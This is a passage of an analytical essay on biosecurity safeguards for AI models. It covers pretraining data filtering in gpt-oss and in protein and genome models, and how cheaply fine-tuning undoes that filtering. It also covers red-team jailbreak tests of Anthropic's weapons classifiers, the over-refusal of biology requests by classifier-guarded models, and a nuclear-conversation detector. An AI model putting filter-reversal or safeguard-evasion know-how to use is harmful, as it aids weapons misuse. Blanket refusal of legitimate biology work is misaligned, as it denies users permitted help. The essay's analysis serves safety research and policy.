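Still, the open-book test probably overstates how much search helps. The summary always contained the answer, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading it. A model with a real search tool has to find the right paper first. It may then have to combine several papers, or notice that one leaves out a step, and background knowledge should help with both. Nobody has measured how much a filtered model struggles with such work, so the test doesn't show that search makes filtering useless.

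The developer of a closed model can also screen search results before the model reads them, using the same kind of classifier that screened the training data. This takes more compute per document than a one-time scan, but only a few documents need checking for each question. Users of an open-weight model could leave out this check.

#### A screener could look things up

The same finding suggests a solution to part of the original dilemma. If a filtered model can use information in its prompt, a developer could leave dangerous biology out of the training data and give a screening model reference material only when it has to judge a difficult request. The material might describe what experts worry about in the relevant field and how routine questions differ from alarming ones.

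This has practical advantages over training the knowledge into the model. The developer can correct the reference in an afternoon, record every use of it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Someone who stole the screener's weights would not get the reference. Li and colleagues had suggested giving approved users the original model instead, but the developer would then have to keep in service, and protect, a model that still contains all of the knowledge.

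There are good reasons to doubt that a screener could rely on looking things up. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about a passage, which is easier than deciding whether a stranger's request is dangerous. The screener would also have to recognize a request as suspicious before searching, and a blandly worded request might never trigger the search.

Anthropic's experience also suggests this, since adding a judgement based on written rules made its filter worse. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the filter used written rules rather than detailed reference material, and sorted web pages rather than screening questions. Still, it suggests that a developer should compare a screener that consults references with one fine-tuned on examples before relying on either.

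Researchers could start on that comparison without training a large model, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, along with versions protected by circuit breaking. Researchers could give each model the same reference text and the same mixture of routine and worrying proxy questions, then count the mistakes. The models are weak by current standards and the team did not train them to follow instructions, so they would need some fine-tuning first. The result would be the first direct measurement of whether a screener can use a reference text in place of knowledge it would otherwise have to learn in pretraining.

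## The gpt-oss release and what developers say they remove

In the same month as those experiments, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that were far more capable than any the researchers had trained. OpenAI had filtered weapons-related text out of the two models' training data, but it disclosed little about the filter and based its decision to release the models on other evidence.

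### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI states in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from an older model, GPT-4o. In the GPT-4o system card (2024), OpenAI wrote only that it had used its moderation software and safety classifiers to remove data that could contribute to information hazards, such as CBRN. Neither document gives the share of text removed or the filters' error rate.

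*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a research paper accompanying the release, reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. This is cruder than filtering because it reduces the material on a subject without singling out the dangerous parts.

Halving the biology data made no visible difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests, but the two models performed about equally well. They concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

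In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on their chosen topics, and this sharply reduced the models' knowledge of hazardous biology. Halving a biology collection probably has less effect because a model trained on the remaining half still encounters most of the important facts several times. The comparison with o4-mini doesn't test the CBRN filter, since the halving is the only difference in data that Wallace and colleagues mention and o4-mini may have had the same filter. OpenAI therefore published a test of only one of its two measures, the halving, which had no detectable effect.

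The released model could still recognise openly dangerous questions. It scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it beat the company's estimate of an expert's score on the same questions. The model had evidently learned a lot about the subject, so its refusals are weak evidence that a model can recognise what it was not taught.

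OpenAI later turned gpt-oss into two moderation models that judge whether a text breaks a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data, so it decided that its earlier estimate of the worst-case risk still applied. Training on examples of weapons-related requests might have made the models better detectors, but it would have weakened the case for relying on that estimate. A company that keeps its detector private has more freedom to include such examples.

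### How dangerous a misuser could make it

To estimate the worst case, Wallace and colleagues acted as a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch. They made private versions of the larger model that almost never refused and tried to make them as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

The biology version had extensive knowledge but was weaker at practical laboratory problems. The table compares its results with the expert scores OpenAI used as reference points.

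| Biology test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below |

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The modified model scored slightly below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on professional hacking puzzles, and none of the models tested could complete a simulated network attack without help.

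Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, and the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of the company's own biology tests. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after the extra training.

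The company also asked how much the release would add to what other open-weight models already offered. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing, and on most biology tests at least one rival scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They had not retrained the rival models to be dangerous, so they probably underestimated what someone could do by misusing them.

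Because small additions can accumulate over many releases, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The worst-case test also did not include training the model on the documents that the CBRN filter had removed, though the team acknowledges that a misuser might gain more this way. Doing so would have given a more realistic upper limit on the danger. It would also have shown whether the filter was useful, because a large increase in the model's capability would mean that the filter had kept something important out. OpenAI was in a better position than any outsider to find out, since it had chosen what to remove.

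### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, to review its methods. It gave them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data it used to retrain the model. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The changes included more training on laboratory protocols and a new test whose answers were not online.

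METR made 17 of the recommendations. METR (2025) describes its task as deliberately narrow. It could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It reviewed how OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, not how well the pretraining filter worked. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published account. It reports that this did not change its conclusions, but that it removed a comparison between the draft and final papers at OpenAI's request.

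METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six most urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not tell METR what they were.

OpenAI's judgement that gpt-oss was below High in biology was close. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published protocols. The conclusion that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High seems to have depended heavily on that test. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Keeping the more capable model behind monitoring makes sense, but without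 the thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell how far below High gpt-oss was.

### What other developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, and cited statements from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They objected that none of the companies had said exactly what or how much it removed, what method it used, or how it judged the result.

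The gpt-oss paper partly answers this, but its only figure is for ordinary biology data. Anthropic's filtering experiment that month was much more detailed, but it used experimental models, and the company did not say whether it had applied the same filter to Claude.

The criticism still holds for Anthropic at least, because its more recent statements are no more specific. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" in the section on training data, but does not explain what the classification is meant to detect. Anthropic used almost the same words for the next version, Fable 5.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review of the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found "no meaningful differences" in that section.

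Whatever Anthropic removed, its models retained much dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, the public model, and Mythos, the restricted one, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". As protections against the 5.1 models helping with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic listed classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty programme, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft, but not data filtering.

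That fits the industry's general approach. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that developers relied more on measures they apply after deployment, because they could implement and assess these more reliably. A vague statement about filtering may therefore omit little of importance for a closed model, but the filter matters more for an open-weight model, which anyone can run without those measures.

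Yet developers of open-weight models have not generally been more forthcoming. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it mentioned data filtering and other unspecified "data mitigations". Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 describes labelling trillions of tokens for qualities including educational value and safety, and using the labels to guide filtering, but does not explain what counted as unsafe. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 covers removing repetitive text and balancing subjects, but does not discuss weapons-related data. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, refers to "safety filtering" in line with the company's commitments. All four companies have since released newer models. Of all these statements, only OpenAI's on gpt-oss names biological knowledge as a target for filtering.

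### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter applies to the models that pose the greatest risk of large-scale harm. Its examples of safety measures include filtering and cleaning training data, monitoring inputs and training models to refuse. Its example of data to remove is text that might teach a model to misrepresent its own reasoning, not text about weapons. Developers who sign must take measures appropriate to the risk, which need not include filtering. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

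The Act itself requires developers to document how they selected and filtered their training data, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Open-weight developers are exempt from this duty unless their models fall into the highest-risk group. Developers have to publish only a summary of their training data, using an official template in which they describe how they removed illegal content. A virology paper is normally legal, so a developer can complete the template without mentioning weapons.

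California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. It leaves the choice of safeguards to developers and lets them redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to state whether they cleaned or modified their training datasets, and why. This comes closer to requiring them to disclose what they removed, but a general sentence may be enough to comply.

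Neither the EU nor California requires developers to remove weapons-related text or to publish details of a filter. The most direct official request comes from China, where a government-backed standards committee published a non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. It calls on developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data.

### How much developers could safely publish

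Developers have good reason to withhold a filter's search terms, because the terms are sensitive in the same way as Esvelt's proposed database of hazardous sequences. If the model is open-weight, someone intent on misuse could also use an exact description of the missing material to choose which documents to collect and train the model on.

That reason applies to the list and the removed documents, but not to the share of text removed, the amount of harmless text lost, or the model's scores on a public proxy test with and without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues published such figures for their own filter. Training a second large model just to measure a filter would be expensive, but a developer could use a smaller model, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

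OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the disappointing result about its biology data. Someone who read only the model card would know that OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology data, and might reasonably assume that the model knew less biology as a result.

Outside reviewers could check the parts that are too sensitive to publish. OpenAI already gave METR and the other reviewers confidential details of the data it used to make gpt-oss more dangerous, so it could presumably let reviewers examine samples of both the text its filter removed and the text it kept. They would need a broader task than METR had, one that includes checking whether the filter works. They would also need to be free to publish their conclusions, with the developer allowed to remove hazardous details but not criticism. In Europe, the AI Office could do some of this checking itself, since it can already ask for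 the documentation.

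## Protein and genome models trained without viruses

OpenAI did not disclose how much weapons-related text it removed before training gpt-oss. The developers of two open-weight biology models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, left out large numbers of viral sequences, described what they had removed, and measured how badly the resulting models predicted viruses. In October 2026 another team tested this kind of filtering on models of several sizes. The filtering weakened the models' knowledge of viruses and hardly affected anything else, but further training on the missing data restored that knowledge for less than $80 in computing.

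### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions or billions of these strings with some letters hidden, and learns to predict the hidden ones from the rest. Evolution has eliminated most combinations that don't work, so a model that predicts well has learned something about what makes a protein function.

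Researchers can then estimate the effect of a mutation without a laboratory experiment. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to the mutated letter and the original. If the mutated letter is much less likely, the mutation probably damages the protein. To test a model, researchers measure how closely its ranking of many mutations matches laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

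In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) used the protein model ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein.

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute and its partners, does similar work with DNA. It learned to predict the next letter in a collection of 9.3 trillion letters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model helps classify mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also write sequences as long as a small bacterial genome.

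The concern is that these models could help someone with biological training predict or design a more dangerous virus. The models don't explain things to novices as a chatbot does.

### What the makers left out

EvolutionaryScale released the weights of ESM3-open, a small version of its protein model ESM3, in June 2024. As a precaution, Hayes and colleagues removed from its training data sequences unique to viruses and proteins from organisms on the US government's Select Agents and Toxins List, which covers the most tightly controlled pathogens and poisons. This came to 10.6 million sequences out of billions. Earlier research had found that a model's performance on a protein depends on how many similar sequences it trained on, so the team expected the removal to make ESM3-open worse at handling these kinds of proteins.

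To check, the team trained a second model with the same compute on unfiltered data. On mutations in viral proteins, the unfiltered model scored 0.28 and ESM3-open scored 0.17. On other proteins, the scores were almost the same, at 0.46 and 0.45. The filter had much less effect on predictions of a viral protein's shape, where accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.63 out of 1.

Hayes and colleagues also tested an older statistical method that compares a protein with its known relatives. It predicted viral mutations substantially better than ESM3-open. Filtering made ESM3-open less useful for this work, but anyone could still get such predictions from the older method. The outside scientists who reviewed ESM3-open before its release all agreed that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

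Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) from Evo 2's training data. They wanted to avoid giving everyone who downloaded the model the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria.

The exclusion had the intended effect. Evo 2's predictions showed no correlation with laboratory measurements of proteins from human viruses, and when its developers tried to make it produce such proteins, the output was essentially random. They didn't train an unfiltered version for comparison, and they warned that further training on a specific task might get around the safeguard.

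Filtering sequences is easier than filtering text, which requires judging whether a passage would help someone make a weapon. Public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can find most viral proteins by their labels. The main complication is that some proteins in other organisms closely resemble viral ones.

### A test at five sizes

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models used the design of ESM-2, a widely used predecessor of ESM3, and all received the same amount of training.

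They compared unfiltered models with models trained after one of four filters:

- all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- proteins from viruses that infect humans

Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones below it removed. At the largest size, the team tried only the two broadest.

The first of three tests measured how well the models predicted hidden letters in proteins they had not seen. Filtering made models of every size worse at this on viral proteins, but the change on other proteins was too small to matter.

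The second test compared predicted mutation effects with laboratory measurements. The third test was to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the chain folds, which is a clue to the protein's shape. The table shows how removing viral proteins changed the scores on these two tests.

| Model size (parameters) | Mutation effects, viral proteins | Contacts, viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
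| 150 million | No significant loss | −1.6 percentage points |
| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.7 percentage points |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.8 percentage points |

On non-viral proteins, the two larger models got slightly better at predicting contacts after filtering, by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

The losses grew with model size because the unfiltered models kept learning about viruses as they got bigger, while the filtered ones learned much less. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's score on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. On non-viral mutations, both rose by about 0.23. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend when they filtered medicine out of text models.

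#### Most of the loss was in one family

Among virus families with enough test sequences to compare, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77 per cent of the largest model's drop in performance at predicting hidden letters. They were also the only family with a clear drop in performance at predicting mutation effects. Their scores fell by an average of 0.342 across six sets of laboratory measurements, and these six sets accounted for over half of the total drop across all 31 viral sets. Scores for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

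This is probably because the unfiltered models had learned the most about retroviruses. A filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and ESM-2 models are relatively poor at predicting viral proteins. A developer who sees a large average drop in performance therefore can't assume that the filter reduced performance on the particular virus they fear. They would have to test each viral family separately.

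At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but performance at predicting viral proteins fell only about 1.6 times as much. Most of the drop was in the families the filter removed, so a model that has never seen one family doesn't become much worse at predicting the others.

The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may explain some of the differences. It also trained the models for less time than the original ESM-2, and the losses were still growing when training stopped, so a fully trained model might lose more. The team did not test whether anyone could use the predictions to do harm.

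### Eighty dollars

The team then trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins it had removed, which restored almost all of the models' performance on viral proteins. At the largest model size, recovering the ability to predict hidden letters cost $47 to $79 in computing, and recovering the ability to predict mutation effects cost less. The extra training made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

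Larger models cost more to restore, because they had further to catch up. The researchers suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about $8,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

Getting the data is the more important obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered text model was about as cheap to retrain, expected the difficulty of assembling good documents to deter attackers. That difficulty mostly disappears for proteins, because the labels used to remove viral proteins from a training set also make them easy to collect. The October 2026 estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable sequences, which the researchers consider reasonable because most of the relevant data is already public.

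Cheap computing would be of little use, however, to someone who could not get the sequences. The models learned about a viral family mainly from that family's own sequences and did not readily generalize from those of other families. The researchers therefore see some promise in controlling access to data, as some biosecurity experts have proposed. Nobody can take back data already in public databases, so such controls would work best for data that laboratories have not yet published.

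Restricting data can make models harder to assess. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governance, cites Evo 2 as evidence that the choice of data shapes what a model can do. It warns that when companies or states hold data that nobody else can see, outsiders can't easily judge the capabilities of models trained on it.

#### What happened with Evo 2

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether further training would undo Evo 2's filter and found that it partly did. After training on viruses that infect humans, the model also became somewhat better than chance at predicting the effects of mutations in a virus it had never seen, though it remained well behind a tool built for that purpose. On unseen viral genomes, its advantage over a version trained further on bacterial viruses was not statistically significant.

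This shows that some ability can return, but Black and colleagues could not measure how much of the lost ability came back, because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison. The modest result could be close to a complete recovery if an unfiltered Evo 2 would also have been mediocre at this task, but if it would have been excellent, most of the filter's effect survived. The team also tested only prediction, not the ability to write new viral sequences.

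Scale AI, which studied Evo 2 with several universities and safety organisations, likewise found that harmful knowledge may persist despite the filtering.

The Evo 2 and protein researchers both withheld the code for their retraining experiments because of the risk of misuse. The protein team also kept its models private, but it published the overall result because developers who rely on filtering need to know that it is easy to reverse.

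### What defenders lose

Scientists who track new variants want to know which mutations matter, and the mutation tests measure a model's ability to predict this. The drop from 0.28 to 0.17 therefore measures both how well the filter worked and how much less useful it made the model to those scientists.

The same drop may hurt defenders more than attackers. Black and colleagues point out that someone misusing a model can tolerate failure much better than someone developing a treatment or vaccine, because an ineffective countermeasure does more harm than an ineffective weapon. An attacker might still be interested in a model that is usually wrong but occasionally right, while a health authority could not rely on it.

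#### Tracking new variants

Protein models can be used for defense. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, a post announcing the model, BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on COVID spike proteins and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. The post does not give the number of false alarms, which matters because a system that flags enough variants will catch all the dangerous ones.

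The example also shows that a surveillance team can add viral data itself. If a skilled attacker can restore a filtered model for less than $80 in computing, a well-equipped health laboratory can too. The filter is a bigger problem for small laboratories with nobody who can retrain a model.

Virologists have argued for wider use of these models. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution*, by Lytras, Lamb and colleagues, sets out a plan for using protein language models to monitor viruses routinely. In *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses*, Gurev, Youssef and colleagues (2025) examined 40 pathogens that the World Health Organization considers pandemic threats, many of which get little surveillance, and found that most had enough data for useful predictions.

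But Gurev and colleagues also found that older methods, which compare a protein with its known relatives, did about as well on viruses as protein language models. A laboratory that has only a filtered model can therefore use those methods instead and lose little performance, although it couldn't combine the two approaches, which worked better than either one alone. The disadvantage of filtering is also likely to increase, because unfiltered models get better at viruses as they get larger.

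#### Designing vaccines

Black and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the viral data used to train models may slow vaccine design, which would matter most during an outbreak. The effect probably depends on the task. A vaccine often contains part of a virus or instructions for making it, and a model trained on little viral protein data would be poorly suited to choosing or improving that part. Antibodies are proteins that the body makes, so a filtered model may still be good at improving them.

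The size of this loss is unknown because neither the ESM3-open tests nor the October 2026 study covered vaccine or antibody design. There is also no documented case in which filtering a model delayed a vaccine or caused scientists to miss a variant. The H5N1 papers left the same gap in the evidence.

#### Screening sequences

Companies that make DNA to order and developers of design tools need to detect potentially dangerous sequences. The simplest check compares a sequence with known ones and doesn't depend on any model's training data. But a newly designed protein may not resemble any known sequence, so researchers also use software that predicts whether it would interact with human proteins.

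Feldman and Feldman (2025) tested three leading tools of this kind on well-studied interactions between viruses and their hosts. The tools missed a substantial number of these interactions, even though their training data included many of the same viruses. Training on viral data is evidently not enough to make a good screener. The test can't measure how much worse a screener trained without viral data would be, because all three tools were trained with it.

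A screener could still use a filtered model's errors as a warning sign. Evo 2, for example, predicts the genomes of human viruses badly. But a screener has to distinguish a dangerous virus from a harmless relative, and the model would predict both equally badly. Rathi and Radford found the same problem with medical text, where some filtered models could recognise the missing subject but had difficulty telling its branches apart. A separate screener trained on viral data would avoid this problem.

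### Alternatives to filtering

Other developers have decided against filtering. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built specifically to study viruses and trained on viral data. It judges the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in the training data infect humans. It contrasts this with AlphaFold 3, whose public web server blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. That restriction leaves the model's knowledge intact, but it works only while users have to go through the server.

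Many of ESM3's makers have since moved to Biohub, a research organisation that released a newer protein model, ESMC, on 27 May 2026. The model card, Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, lists three large sequence collections as training data and does not mention removing viruses from them. Biohub reports that it tested the model for abilities relevant to misuse and decided to release the weights based on its risk assessments. Its website blocks keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, but people who download the model can use it without those checks.

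If Biohub left the viruses in the training data, the choice is easier to defend because others could easily have undone a filter. But it would give up the modest protection that filtering offers against people who can run a model but not retrain it. With no filter and public weights, the case for releasing the model would depend almost entirely on whether Biohub's risk assessment was right.

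## Anthropic's separate weapons classifiers and what they caught

The developer of a closed model can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and use a second model to monitor its conversations. Anthropic published a design for this kind of system in early 2025 and has since built versions covering chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The system has also monitored real users, and in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which biologists had used Claude for research that alarmed the company.

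### Rules, examples and a second model

The method starts with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what the guarded model may and may not discuss. For example, the chemical weapons rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The researchers found the list of permitted subjects essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

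A version of Claude without refusal training then writes questions that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rewords these examples so that the classifier does not depend on particular phrases. The team also adds artificial attempts to get past the safeguards and harmless questions from contractors.

Finally, the team fine-tunes two language models on the collection to act as classifiers. One checks the user's question. The other updates a score for Claude's answer after every token and cuts the answer off if the score passes a limit. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

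Training the classifiers on artificial examples shows that a detector can be built without collecting real weapons documents. It leaves open whether a detector can work without dangerous technical knowledge, because the model that wrote the examples was able to write harmful answers, and the classifiers were themselves Claude models that had been through ordinary pretraining.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same examples, and the larger models made better classifiers. Larger models usually know more, but they also understand text better, so the result doesn't show which of these improved the classifiers.

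The team also compared its fine-tuned classifiers with a larger Claude model that was given only instructions, which in one version included 32 worked examples. The smaller fine-tuned models blocked more attacks and refused fewer ordinary requests. Like the company's experience with its pretraining filter, this is some evidence against a screener that looks up dangerous biology only when needed, although a few worked examples are not the same as a good reference text.

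### Protection, refusals and cost

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype of the classifiers. They invited 405 people to try to make Claude answer ten weapons-related questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all of them. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

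The team then built an improved version covering only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95 per cent of attacks, compared with 14 per cent for Claude's ordinary refusal training. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

Together, these figures give too favourable an impression. The human testers attacked the prototype, not the improved version, so the strongest evidence of protection and the low refusal rate come from different systems. The low rate also depends on the narrow subject. When the team applied the improved method to the broader CBRN rules, the system refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. Refusals also rose more on chemistry questions than on traffic in general.

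A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described several successors. Testers had found weaknesses in judging questions and answers separately, so the new classifiers read each answer together with the question that led to it. This was safer but used 50% more compute. To reduce that, the team put a lighter detector first and sent only the conversations it flagged to one that uses more compute. In the final version, the first detector is a probe that reads Claude's internal activity.

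The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses per million test requests | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
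| Small classifier, then a larger one | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in extra computing. If the older system still added about 24 per cent to the computing needed, the final one would add less than 1 per cent. The improvement in protection is less certain, because the rates at which testers found serious weaknesses are based on very few cases and the systems did not all guard the same Claude model. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in the older system, then two, five and one in its successors. During an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a method that worked on all eight test questions.

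Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent in the earlier paper. The improvement is much smaller when compared with the 0.073 per cent they themselves measured for the older type of system. They measured the 0.05 per cent in December 2025 by running the final system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything.

### Ten thousand false alarms

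Whether a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is negligible depends on how rare harmful conversations are, which nobody outside the companies knows. A hypothetical example shows what happens if they are very rare.

Suppose that users have 10 million conversations with a model and that 100 of these are harmful. A detector catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

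- Harmful conversations caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless conversations flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001, or about 10,000
- Share of flagged conversations that are harmful: 95 ÷ 10,095, or about 0.9 per cent

The detector classifies 99.9 per cent of all conversations correctly, but more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. A person spending five minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 840 hours to read them all.

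Raising the classifier's catch rate from 95 to 99 per cent would find only four more harmful conversations, while cutting the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would prevent about 9,000 false flags.

The false alarms would also fall unevenly across users. Most will involve people who ask about subjects close to weapons, such as biology, because their questions look more like weapons requests. If one conversation in a hundred is about biology and nearly all the false alarms fall among those, a detector with an overall error rate of 0.1 per cent turns away about one biology conversation in ten.

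So the hard part of the job is telling apart two conversations about the same virus. This is also the ability filtered models seemed most likely to lose in the experiments on medical text.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests. The system passed blocked requests to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected to frustrate legitimate users but preferred this to delaying the model by weeks or months.

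In August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent. Most of the gain went to people asking about laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. The system still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biologists.

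Anthropic got this improvement without changing what Fable 5 had learned in pretraining. Better rules and examples were enough to separate a patient's question from a virologist's but, at least by August, not one virologist's question from another's. Anthropic proposes to solve this by checking who the virologists are.

### A nuclear detector built without the secrets

Much of what governments know about nuclear weapons is secret, and they cannot give it to a private company as training data. It therefore matters in practice whether a detector can be built without dangerous material. Anthropic tried to build one this way with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the result on 21 August 2025.

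NNSA staff had spent about a year testing Claude in a secure environment. According to Anthropic, the agency then drew up a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated artificial test questions. The agency checked the classifier's results, and the two sides repeated the process.

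The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful test questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its verdicts were correct. Its only errors were missed harmful questions. These were 5.2 per cent of the harmful questions and 3.8 per cent of all questions, which implies that about 73 per cent of the test questions were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 questions, so only about 80 of them would have been harmless. That is too few to show that the rate of false alarms is low. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless questions would still have about a 9 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.97⁸⁰).

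The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Software that summarises several flagged conversations together then identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who had not been told it was running.

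This is good evidence that an agency can share the ability to spot a worrying conversation without sharing the secrets. Someone who wants to build a weapon has to ask about it, and the subject and direction of their questions can reveal their intent even to a detector that couldn't answer them. The test is weaker evidence that a detector would catch a question that looks dangerous only to someone who knows the secrets. The agency could write such questions, test the detector on them privately, and report only the score.

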